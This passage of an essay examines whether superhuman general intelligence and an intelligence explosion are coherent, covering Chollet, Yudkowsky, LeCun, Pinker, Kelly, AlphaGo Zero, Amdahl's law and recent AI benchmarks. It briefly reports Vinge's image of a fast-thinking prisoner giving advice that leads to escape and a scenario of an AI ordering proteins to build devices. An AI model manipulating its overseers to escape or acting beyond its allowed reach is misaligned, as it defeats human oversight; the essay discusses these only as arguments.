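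Yudkowsky made the same objection in more detail. He used a series of predictors to show what "more general" can mean when nothing is perfectly general. Each tries to predict the next flip of a coin that may be biased, and each can cope with a wider range of worlds than the one before.

The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and it never adjusts to any other coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. It assumes that the coin has some fixed frequency of heads and that, before the first flip, every frequency is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives

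probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any flips and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, 146 heads in 200 flips bring the estimate to 0.728, almost as accurate as a fixed guess of 0.73. If the true frequency is 7%, 14 heads in 200 flips bring the estimate to 0.074, while the fixed guess is still 0.73. Laplace's rule does slightly worse than the fixed guess when the true frequency is 73%, but far better at a great many other frequencies.

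Humans come next, because they also notice the order of the flips. After the sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule gives heads a 4/11 chance, and the estimate approaches 1/3 as the pattern continues. A person soon sees that heads comes up on every third flip and predicts it with near-certainty. Solomonoff induction ranks highest. It is an idealised method that assigns a weight to every sequence a computer program could generate, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It can learn any pattern that a compact program produces, though no real computer can run it. Yudkowsky added that even in a world of pure chance, a general predictor need not do much worse than a 50-50 guess.

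This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, because a problem can be as broad as finding whatever simple process generates a sequence. It is weaker as evidence about people. Yudkowsky called the ordering informal and placed humans in it by example, not by measurement. Someone who watches 200 flips without counting may well estimate the frequency less accurately than Laplace's formula does. Solomonoff induction also assumes unlimited computation, which no real mind has.

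Yudkowsky then applied the idea to the octopus. He argued that humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. He considered it an open empirical question whether a human brain could run an octopus's body. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess, unable to learn any body but its own. Or it might be able to learn an octopus's body slowly, like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already on record, which also starts at 0.73. After a thousand further flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate would fall to 0.13, and after ten thousand to about 0.08.

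People can also draw on more than the brain's movement system. Yudkowsky expected that they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aircraft, or could use Keras, Chollet's own software, to train a neural network to do it. Chollet's example makes it plausible that the brain starts with strong assumptions about its body, but neither the thought experiment nor the theorem shows how much experience it would take to overcome them.

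### Generality within a scope

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) accepted the mathematical point, noting that the theorem counts every problem equally, which is not true of the tasks relevant to our universe. He still held that learning requires assumptions, but now described the brain's innate assumptions as the source of human learning ability rather than a limit on it. He also still thought human intelligence was highly specialised, citing evidence about what people find hard.

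People have too little working memory to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they plan poorly beyond a few years. They are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, and their route is often close to the shortest possible. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much worse in three, and almost helpless in four. Chollet connected this with brain systems that evolved for navigating a flat landscape.

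He compared the mind to the body. A very fit person does well at many sports but could not survive on Venus. Yet bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball, because evolution favours adaptability. Similarly, people can learn the piano and linear algebra, which played no part in their evolution, but they cannot do most conceivable tasks.

All this is good evidence that human intelligence is general within a limited scope. It is much weaker evidence that humans are specialised in being human as octopuses are in being octopuses, since humans have come to do quantum mechanics and rocket engineering. Physics, strategy and programming all lie within the human scope, so a machine with the same scope would be as general as the explosion argument requires. Tools also extend some of the limits. Anyone with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers,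 and mathematicians calculate in four dimensions without being able to picture them. Chollet agreed that collaboration and external aids make people more general, but considered the gain incremental and still far from universal ability.

He concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree and saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. Engineers might build systems that generalise better than people, or over a broader range of tasks, and he wrote that these would have intelligence "beyond that of humans". His earlier objections about environment and self-improvement could still hold, but this concession is hard to reconcile with the view that superhuman general ability is a confused idea.

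### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's 2019 paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He thought skill alone was a poor measure because developers can raise it with built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

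In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average contribution over the scope. The full formula also allows for the different courses of training that a system might go through, so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

The scope is the set of tasks we choose for comparing systems, and the value is the weight we choose to give each task. Chollet chose the tasks that matter to humans, because he thought no other scope could be assessed yet. Skill is performance in the evaluation that follows training. It belongs to the finished product of learning, which Chollet calls a skill program, rather than the learner. When engineers write a chess program by hand, the program's skill comes from their intelligence.

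Priors are the task-relevant information a system has before training. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task well enough and measures priors as the fraction of its length that the untrained system supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, as a fraction of the same length. Repetition counts only while the system can still learn from it, so if a learner masters a task in ten steps, its experience stops growing after the tenth, even if training continues.

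Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Suppose the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a test point of −0.1 whose correct label is "true". A program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the test point right, but it is longer. If the simplest rule from training is good enough for the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

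Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6, with value and skill both set to 1. Each starts with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second 0.7. They score 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score close to zero, however well it performed, because it would have nothing left to generalise. The definition therefore gives "twice as intelligent" a meaning, but only relative to the chosen tasks and weights.

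Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as a practical substitute. AI models have since nearly saturated its first version, according to *PotARCin* (2026), which still uses his definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a test built from one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) welcomes the definition but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one.

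The larger difficulty in applying Chollet's definition to the explosion argument is that Good and Bostrom defined their machines by what they can do, not by how efficiently they learned to do it. A system that surpassed every expert after a million times as much training would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but might rate poorly by Chollet's. Chollet could reply that such a system will fail where no training data exists, such as at the frontier of research. That would be a serious weakness, but only experiments can establish whether heavily trained systems have it.

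### LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialists

The dispute became public again in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many we cannot imagine. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the memory to search through enough sequences of moves.

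Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general" and argued that they approximate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He said such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

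Each of them chose an unhelpful standard for general intelligence. Nothing is good at every possible problem, so no intelligence would be general by that standard. If a general intelligence only has to be capable of any computation given unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s qualifies, since it too approximates a Turing machine. Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is better evidence than his theoretical argument, because it concerns what people have achieved with the time and memory they had.

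A few weeks later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they confused the two kinds of intelligence and say that humans have neither. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

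They also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They again cite the no free lunch theorem, and reason that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. An AI that both predicts the shapes of proteins and folds laundry is unlikely to predict those shapes as well as one that does nothing else. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which became so accurate at predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that one task.

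AlphaFold is good evidence that a dedicated system can be the best choice for a well-defined job. The argument about energy is less convincing, because it does not account for what tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it divided its work among specialised internal parts, and such a system would be a general intelligence to anyone who used it.

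They propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They consider this close to Chollet's definition but object to his word "general", which they think is contradictory when applied to anything as limited as a human mind. Yet a machine that could quickly learn to beat people at any human task would soon meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so their objection to generality is largely about terminology.

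## Whether environment and culture limit what a mind can do

Even a machine with general ability might achieve little if what it can do depends on its surroundings. Chollet made much of this in his 2017 essay, where he accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a "brain in jar" that can grow smarter regardless of its situation. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, knew of no major technical writer on the subject who believed that, himself and Bostrom included. They really disagreed about how much the surroundings matter, and on this Chollet's essay runs together three claims:

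1. **Development:** a mind cannot develop without a body and a culture to grow up in.
2. **Storage:** most of what people can do lies in their culture, not in their individual brains.
3. **Bottleneck:** in today's world the environment, not the brain, holds intelligence back. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary input to a process, which limits the whole however much the other inputs improve.

The bottleneck claim does not follow from the other two. A student may need a library and get nearly all her knowledge from it, yet the limit on her learning may be her own memory and patience. The bottleneck claim is also the only one of the three that directly threatens the argument for an explosion, because it implies that a better brain would gain very little by itself.

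### Feral children and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago

Chollet supported the development claim by citing feral children, who grow up outside human society. He wrote that they become in effect animals and can no longer acquire human behaviour or language when they return. He admitted that the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because these children missed ordinary care as well as culture, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have developed. Still, hardly anyone doubts that children need other people to learn a language, so a modest version of the claim holds.

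Yudkowsky answered that a mind's need for an environment is weak evidence of how much the environment supplies. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly if a child sees nothing, but this does not mean that it starts as a blank slate and gets everything from the light. Brain development can come to depend on whatever was always present, and our ancestors' children always had both light and company. There was therefore no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them, so the lack of such a brain does not show that it is impossible. Chollet partly agreed about what is inborn. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as finding it convincing that the human ability to develop language is innate, as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued. Culture is thus necessary but not sufficient for a human mind. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, for example, have not learned to talk.

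An AI system can meet the development requirement more easily than a child can. Its training data take the place of an upbringing, and developers need to provide them only once because they can copy the trained system. Yudkowsky noted that every human, by contrast, has to start from scratch.

To support his claim that human intelligence is stored largely outside the brain, Chollet described a person of high potential born 10,000 years ago. This person would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. They would have lacked what Chollet called externalised intelligence, the problem-solving ability that lies in language, tools, books and institutions. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that human intelligence is "largely externalized, contained not in our brain but in our civilization".

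History supports this thought experiment well. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams observes that Plato and Aristotle were almost certainly more intelligent than most people alive today, yet most people today have a far more accurate view of the universe. He credits cumulative culture, our ability to store knowledge and improve it from one generation to the next. To explain how a more capable mind can seem magical to a less capable one, Yudkowsky gave the example of someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner. That person would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. But human brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so accumulated knowledge must account for the gap.

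Culture and the brain determine what a mind can do much as length and width determine the area of a rectangle, so it makes no sense to ask which contributes more. The storage claim is therefore misleading when it is read as giving culture a large share of the credit and the brain a small one. Culture explains the difference between Plato and a modern schoolchild, while the brain explains the difference between that child and a chimpanzee in the same house. Yudkowsky relied on the comparison with chimpanzees, writing that they are also parts of a larger system and that this did not stop humans from becoming much smarter than they are. If brain and culture multiply each other's effects, a better brain could achieve a great deal more with the culture we already have.

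### Very clever people, cats and emus

Chollet's main evidence that something outside the brain limits what people can do was the lives of people with very high IQs. He argued that if the brain were decisive, they would solve problems everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person of today.

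Yudkowsky quoted Aaronson's reply as "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky objected that human brains vary too little to support the conclusion, and compared people to cars of the same make and model with the same engine. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour them for that purpose. Complicated machinery in the brain must therefore be nearly universal, and Einstein cannot have had much that other people lacked. His brain was also not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than theirs.

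Yudkowsky is right that if human brains are almost alike, environment will explain most of the differences in what people achieve, and that we can't infer from this what a very different mind could do. He said he could easily imagine a world in which von Neumann was no more impressive than he was in ours, yet a far larger and faster brain would accomplish a great deal. This shows that the lives of brilliant people are consistent with either view, but it doesn't establish whether environment would hold back such a brain in our world.

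Chollet also argued that only whole civilisations, never individuals, create something as difficult as AI. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. People evidently combine their brainpower inefficiently, perhaps because speech carries so little information. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the game is evidence against the advantage of large groups, not against the importance of inherited knowledge.

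In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski used examples of animals to dispute the link between intelligence and control. His first was that Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. He defended using a disabled man as the example because a new AI would have no body and would also have to persuade people to do what it wanted. He argued that a body might not help, since even Einstein, whom he described as burly, would have had to use force on the cat. Force has nothing to do with intelligence, he said, and the cat might have resisted successfully. His example for groups was Australia in the 1930s, which sent soldiers with machine guns on trucks to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered into the countryside, and the army lost what Australians call the Emu War.

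These examples show that a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee success at a particular task with particular means, but not that the advantage is usually of little use. People, unlike cats, understand speech and often act on what they hear. The emus' victory was also unusual. Even Pinker, who did not believe in an AI takeover, remarked that humans had used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate less intelligent animals.

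### Pinker on testing explanations against reality

In *Enlightenment Now*, adapted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker argued that the environment should hold back even a very powerful mind. He thought that people who fear superintelligence confuse it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real mind has to learn about objects and people by dealing with them, one domain at a time. "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law," he wrote, referring to the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. We gain knowledge by "formulating explanations and testing them against reality", and running an algorithm faster is no substitute. Reading everything on the internet would not make a machine omniscient, because the data would still be finite. In a later chapter,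 *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker added that the pace of events in the physical world governs how fast anyone can learn this way.

He is right that some knowledge can only be gained by waiting for events to happen. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however quickly the researchers think. But his argument doesn't establish how many tests a mind needs. Yudkowsky warned against passing from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that it slows everything down", and two investigators can learn very different amounts from the same results. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments set the pace of laboratory science, AI can compare past results with rival hypotheses on a scale no person could manage, and so improve the design of the next experiment. The argument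 for superintelligence also doesn't require omniscience, since human knowledge is finite too.

In some fields, a computer can carry out the test. A program can check each step of a mathematical proof, or play out a board game to see whether a strategy wins. In these fields, running an algorithm faster lets it test more ideas against reality.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence on this available to the critics was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that took the board position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, and it usually found a better move than the network alone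 would have chosen.

The program started with random play and learned by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of the squared parameters)

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of that result. If v is 0.2, the first term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match those from the search, π. The last term discourages extreme parameter values. An improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to imitate. A new version began generating the games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

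Silver and colleagues trained the program twice:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online |
| Match result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

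In the first run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee for several months. A side experiment gives better evidence about the value of culture. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Training on human games helped at first but later became a handicap. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences of professional play and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

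Yudkowsky concluded that machines are not bound by the limits of human ability. He argued that no human could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the masters, and he saw no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human methods of reasoning and science, as a machine had in Go. He also pointed out that human civilisation had taught itself without outside help.

The AlphaGo Zero experiment refutes the idea that a machine can surpass human culture only by inheriting it. But the program still needed a lot of experience. It played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The program could play about 19 a second because its whole environment ran inside a computer.

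Few subjects let a program teach itself the way AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the consequences of moves and to score finished games. They also told it that a Go position means the same when the board is rotated or reflected. They said their method applied most directly to games like Go, in which both players see everything, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, but it too could practise on an exact copy of the game. Nobody has an exact copy of a human cell or a national economy. People had to learn about such things by trying their ideas on the world, which took thousands of years. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would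 help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

### Recorded culture and new mathematics

Large language models are a more direct test of Chollet's claims, because they learn from the externalised intelligence he described. Before training, such a network can do nothing useful. After it has processed a large part of the world's digitised books, articles and computer code, it can answer questions across more fields than any person has studied. This strongly supports the storage claim, since the model's knowledge plainly came from the culture. It also makes the claim much weaker as an argument that culture is an obstacle to AI, because a machine can now take in most of the written record in one course of training. Skills that nobody has written down are harder to acquire this way.

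*Limits to Learning* argues for a more pessimistic conclusion, that data set a fundamental limit to intelligence of any kind. It combines the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data and computing power. If the argument is right, models that learn from human writing might reach the limits of human knowledge but not go beyond them.

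AI systems have since gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs establish that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. In December Anthropic published a five-page paper with a counterexample that answers a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional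 spaces. The paper is described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

These results are hard to reconcile with the bottleneck claim. Mathematicians had the same published literature as the machines and needed no laboratory. The problems stayed open for decades because nobody had thought of the right argument, so in this field human brains were the limit. Chollet could reply that AI is one of civilisation's tools, so better AI is a better environment. But if every improvement in machine minds counts as a better environment, no evidence could count against the claim.

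Inherited knowledge still matters in mathematics. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, reports that AI-assisted searches raised a record for elliptic curves, a family of equations important in number theory, from 29 to 32 within a few months. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

### Laboratories and software firms

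Outside mathematics, Pinker's argument holds up better. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and examined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But many said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and checking results. The scientists also reported that they spent substantial time verifying what AI had produced and that research was drifting towards safer questions.

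These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study led largely by Google staff. A longer queue of ideas also does not prove that discovery has failed to speed up, because a laboratory that tests twice as many hypotheses as before will still fall behind if it thinks of three times as many. Still, the general pattern appears elsewhere. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research-related messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that experimental testing remains slow and expensive, and that AI's clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good datasets.

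The gains from AI also shrink between code and product in software, even though a programmer, like a mathematician, needs no laboratory, and a computer can run the finished program at once. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

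*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) identified one of the causes from records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, colleagues took longer to review each code change, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. Unlike a slow experiment, this delay comes from a shortage of human attention, so a machine that people trusted to review code would remove much of it. Such a machine could not increase demand for software, though, and the download figures suggest that demand may be the next limit.

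## Whether a faster mind is a more intelligent mind

The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on the assumption that faster hardware gives faster thought, and faster thought gives faster results. This conflates finishing work sooner, doing more of it, and being able to do new kinds of work. A translator who works twice as fast finishes a page in half the time and gets through twice as many pages in a year. But she still can't translate a language she doesn't know, and extra time helps her learn it only if she is able to. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person will reach the same answers sooner and produce more of them, but it is much less obvious that it could solve problems people can't.

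### Bostrom's fast human and Vinge's fast dog

Bostrom's case for speed superintelligence requires no new kind of thinking. In his 2014 book he imagined a copy of a human brain running on a very fast computer. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (eight million hours is 913 years). Bostrom recognised that such a mind would find the physical world very slow and would therefore prefer to work with digital objects.

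This much speed would make it possible to solve some problems that people don't have time to solve. No human mathematician could finish a proof that needs 300 years of thought, but the copy running a million times faster would finish it in under three hours.

Two decades earlier, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, had explained why speed might not be enough. He called a human-level mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how. He imagined a dog that thinks extremely fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

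Vinge thought speed alone could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about 32 seconds to the captors. Vinge had little doubt that, over several such years, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom.

Repeated attempts at a problem show how Bostrom's copy differs from the dog. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

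1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, then a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, but if q is zero, as it is for a dog attempting calculus, even a million attempts will all fail.

People also learn from their attempts, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed. Humans went from stone tools to quantum mechanics with essentially the same brains, while dogs accumulated nothing comparable. This is good evidence that a human-level mind could discover a great deal given enough time. But humanity also had new observations and a steady supply of new minds, and running a mind faster provides neither. Some ideas may be as far beyond us as calculus is beyond a dog, and we could not give an example of one.

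### Kelly on thinking without experiments

Kelly objected mainly that experiments take time, however fast a mind thinks. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he used the title word for the belief that thought alone can solve problems that really need experiments. He was answering people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to transform technology almost at once. He quoted a scenario from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in which an AI works out how to design proteins within hours and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. The institute had remarked that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly thought this remark revealed the mistake of relying on thought alone.

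Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Researchers need new data, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. A fast simulation does not remove the delay, because someone has to check it against real cells. He added that even vastly smarter physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepted that AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask, but he did not expect discoveries in its first day or even its first year.

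The example of the physicists goes too far, because people can still make new discoveries from old data. In 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. AlphaFold is a more mixed case. It can predict the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment, but DeepMind trained it on shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

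Kelly, like Pinker, does not establish how many experiments a project needs, and more thought can reduce the number. Suppose a project takes ten years, four of thinking and six of waiting for results. Instant thinking would cut it to six years. If the researchers also planned so well that they could skip half the experiments, it would take three. The second saving depends on how much the extra thinking improves the plan.

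### How much a partial speed-up helps

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster:

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took up, and s is the factor by which it speeds up. The ten-year project has a p of 0.4, so faster thinking can never make it more than about 1.7 times as fast. Larger values of p allow larger gains:

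| Speed-up of the faster part (s) | Gain if p = 0.5 | Gain if p = 0.8 | Gain if p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 48 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 50 |

If p is 0.8, a tenfold speed-up already achieves most of the possible gain, and a further hundredfold increase adds little. A small difference in p matters far more at high speeds. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.98 makes the gain from a thousandfold speed-up almost ten times as large.

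Chollet wrote in his 2017 essay that our brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which amounts to a p close to zero for the researchers' thinking. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI called this "a startling assertion". He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster in a virtual world, where they could use computers but could not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast. If only the computers ran a thousand times faster, he guessed, progress would be at most five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, his guesses correspond to a p of about 0.98 for thinking and at most 0.8 for computing.

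These are guesses, and they cannot both be right if computing takes up 80% of the time and researchers keep working the same way. Thinking would take up at most 20%, so even infinitely fast researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.25. The guesses are compatible if computing takes up far less time, or if faster researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky expected them to run less ambitious experiments that finished sooner and used less computing power. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that the work stays the same.

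### What longer thinking buys in current models

Language models offer a way to measure how much a mind gains from more time. Many write out intermediate steps before answering, and users can choose how much effort, and therefore computation, a model puts into a task. A model that ran four times faster could do four times as much of this work before a deadline, so the benefit of longer thinking indicates how much extra speed would help.

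Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two models at medium and maximum effort. The company had each model build 50 web applications from written specifications. Other AI programs then tested the applications by clicking through them, and the score is the average share of tests an application passed. Each model worked alone and also as the leader of a team, with up to five assistants at a time.

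| Model and effort | Working alone | Leading a team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Working alone, GPT-6 Sol failed about half as many tests at maximum effort as at medium effort, but took three times as long and cost four times as much. Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly six times as much at maximum effort, with no significant change in its score. The costs are averages per application, and the times are medians.

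Extra thinking helped the model that started lower, and then both models levelled off at around 90%. That ceiling might be due to the models' abilities or to flaws in the tests, and Vals AI ran each combination only once, on one kind of work. An average score also cannot show whether GPT-6 Sol solved problems it could not solve at medium effort, or succeeded more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

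### Many minds in parallel

A company with more computers can run more copies of a model instead of running one copy faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical future in which ten H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, could run either one AI researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 researchers at human speed. In principle, the fast researcher could do all the work of the 50 by doing their tasks one after another, and it would not have to explain its findings to colleagues. The 50 could not always match the fast researcher, because some steps depend on the results of earlier steps.

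The game between Kasparov and the World, which Yudkowsky cited in his reply to Chollet, tested the effect of adding more players rather than of thinking faster. Kasparov's opponents lost, but they held out for 62 moves, so the group probably played much better than most of its members could have alone. A single player who could think thousands of times faster would not have needed to discuss each move or vote on it.

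In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied Amdahl's law to teams of up to five AI agents. Each team had 20 programming jobs. In one condition nearly all the jobs were independent, in another half of them formed a chain in which each job depended on the previous one, and in a third most jobs depended on others. Under the law, five agents that can share 90%, 50% or 20% of the work can finish at most 3.6, 1.7 or 1.2 times as fast as one. The measured gains fell in the same order, with almost none when most jobs depended on others. Even when most jobs were independent, teams using two of the three models tested fell well short of the limit.

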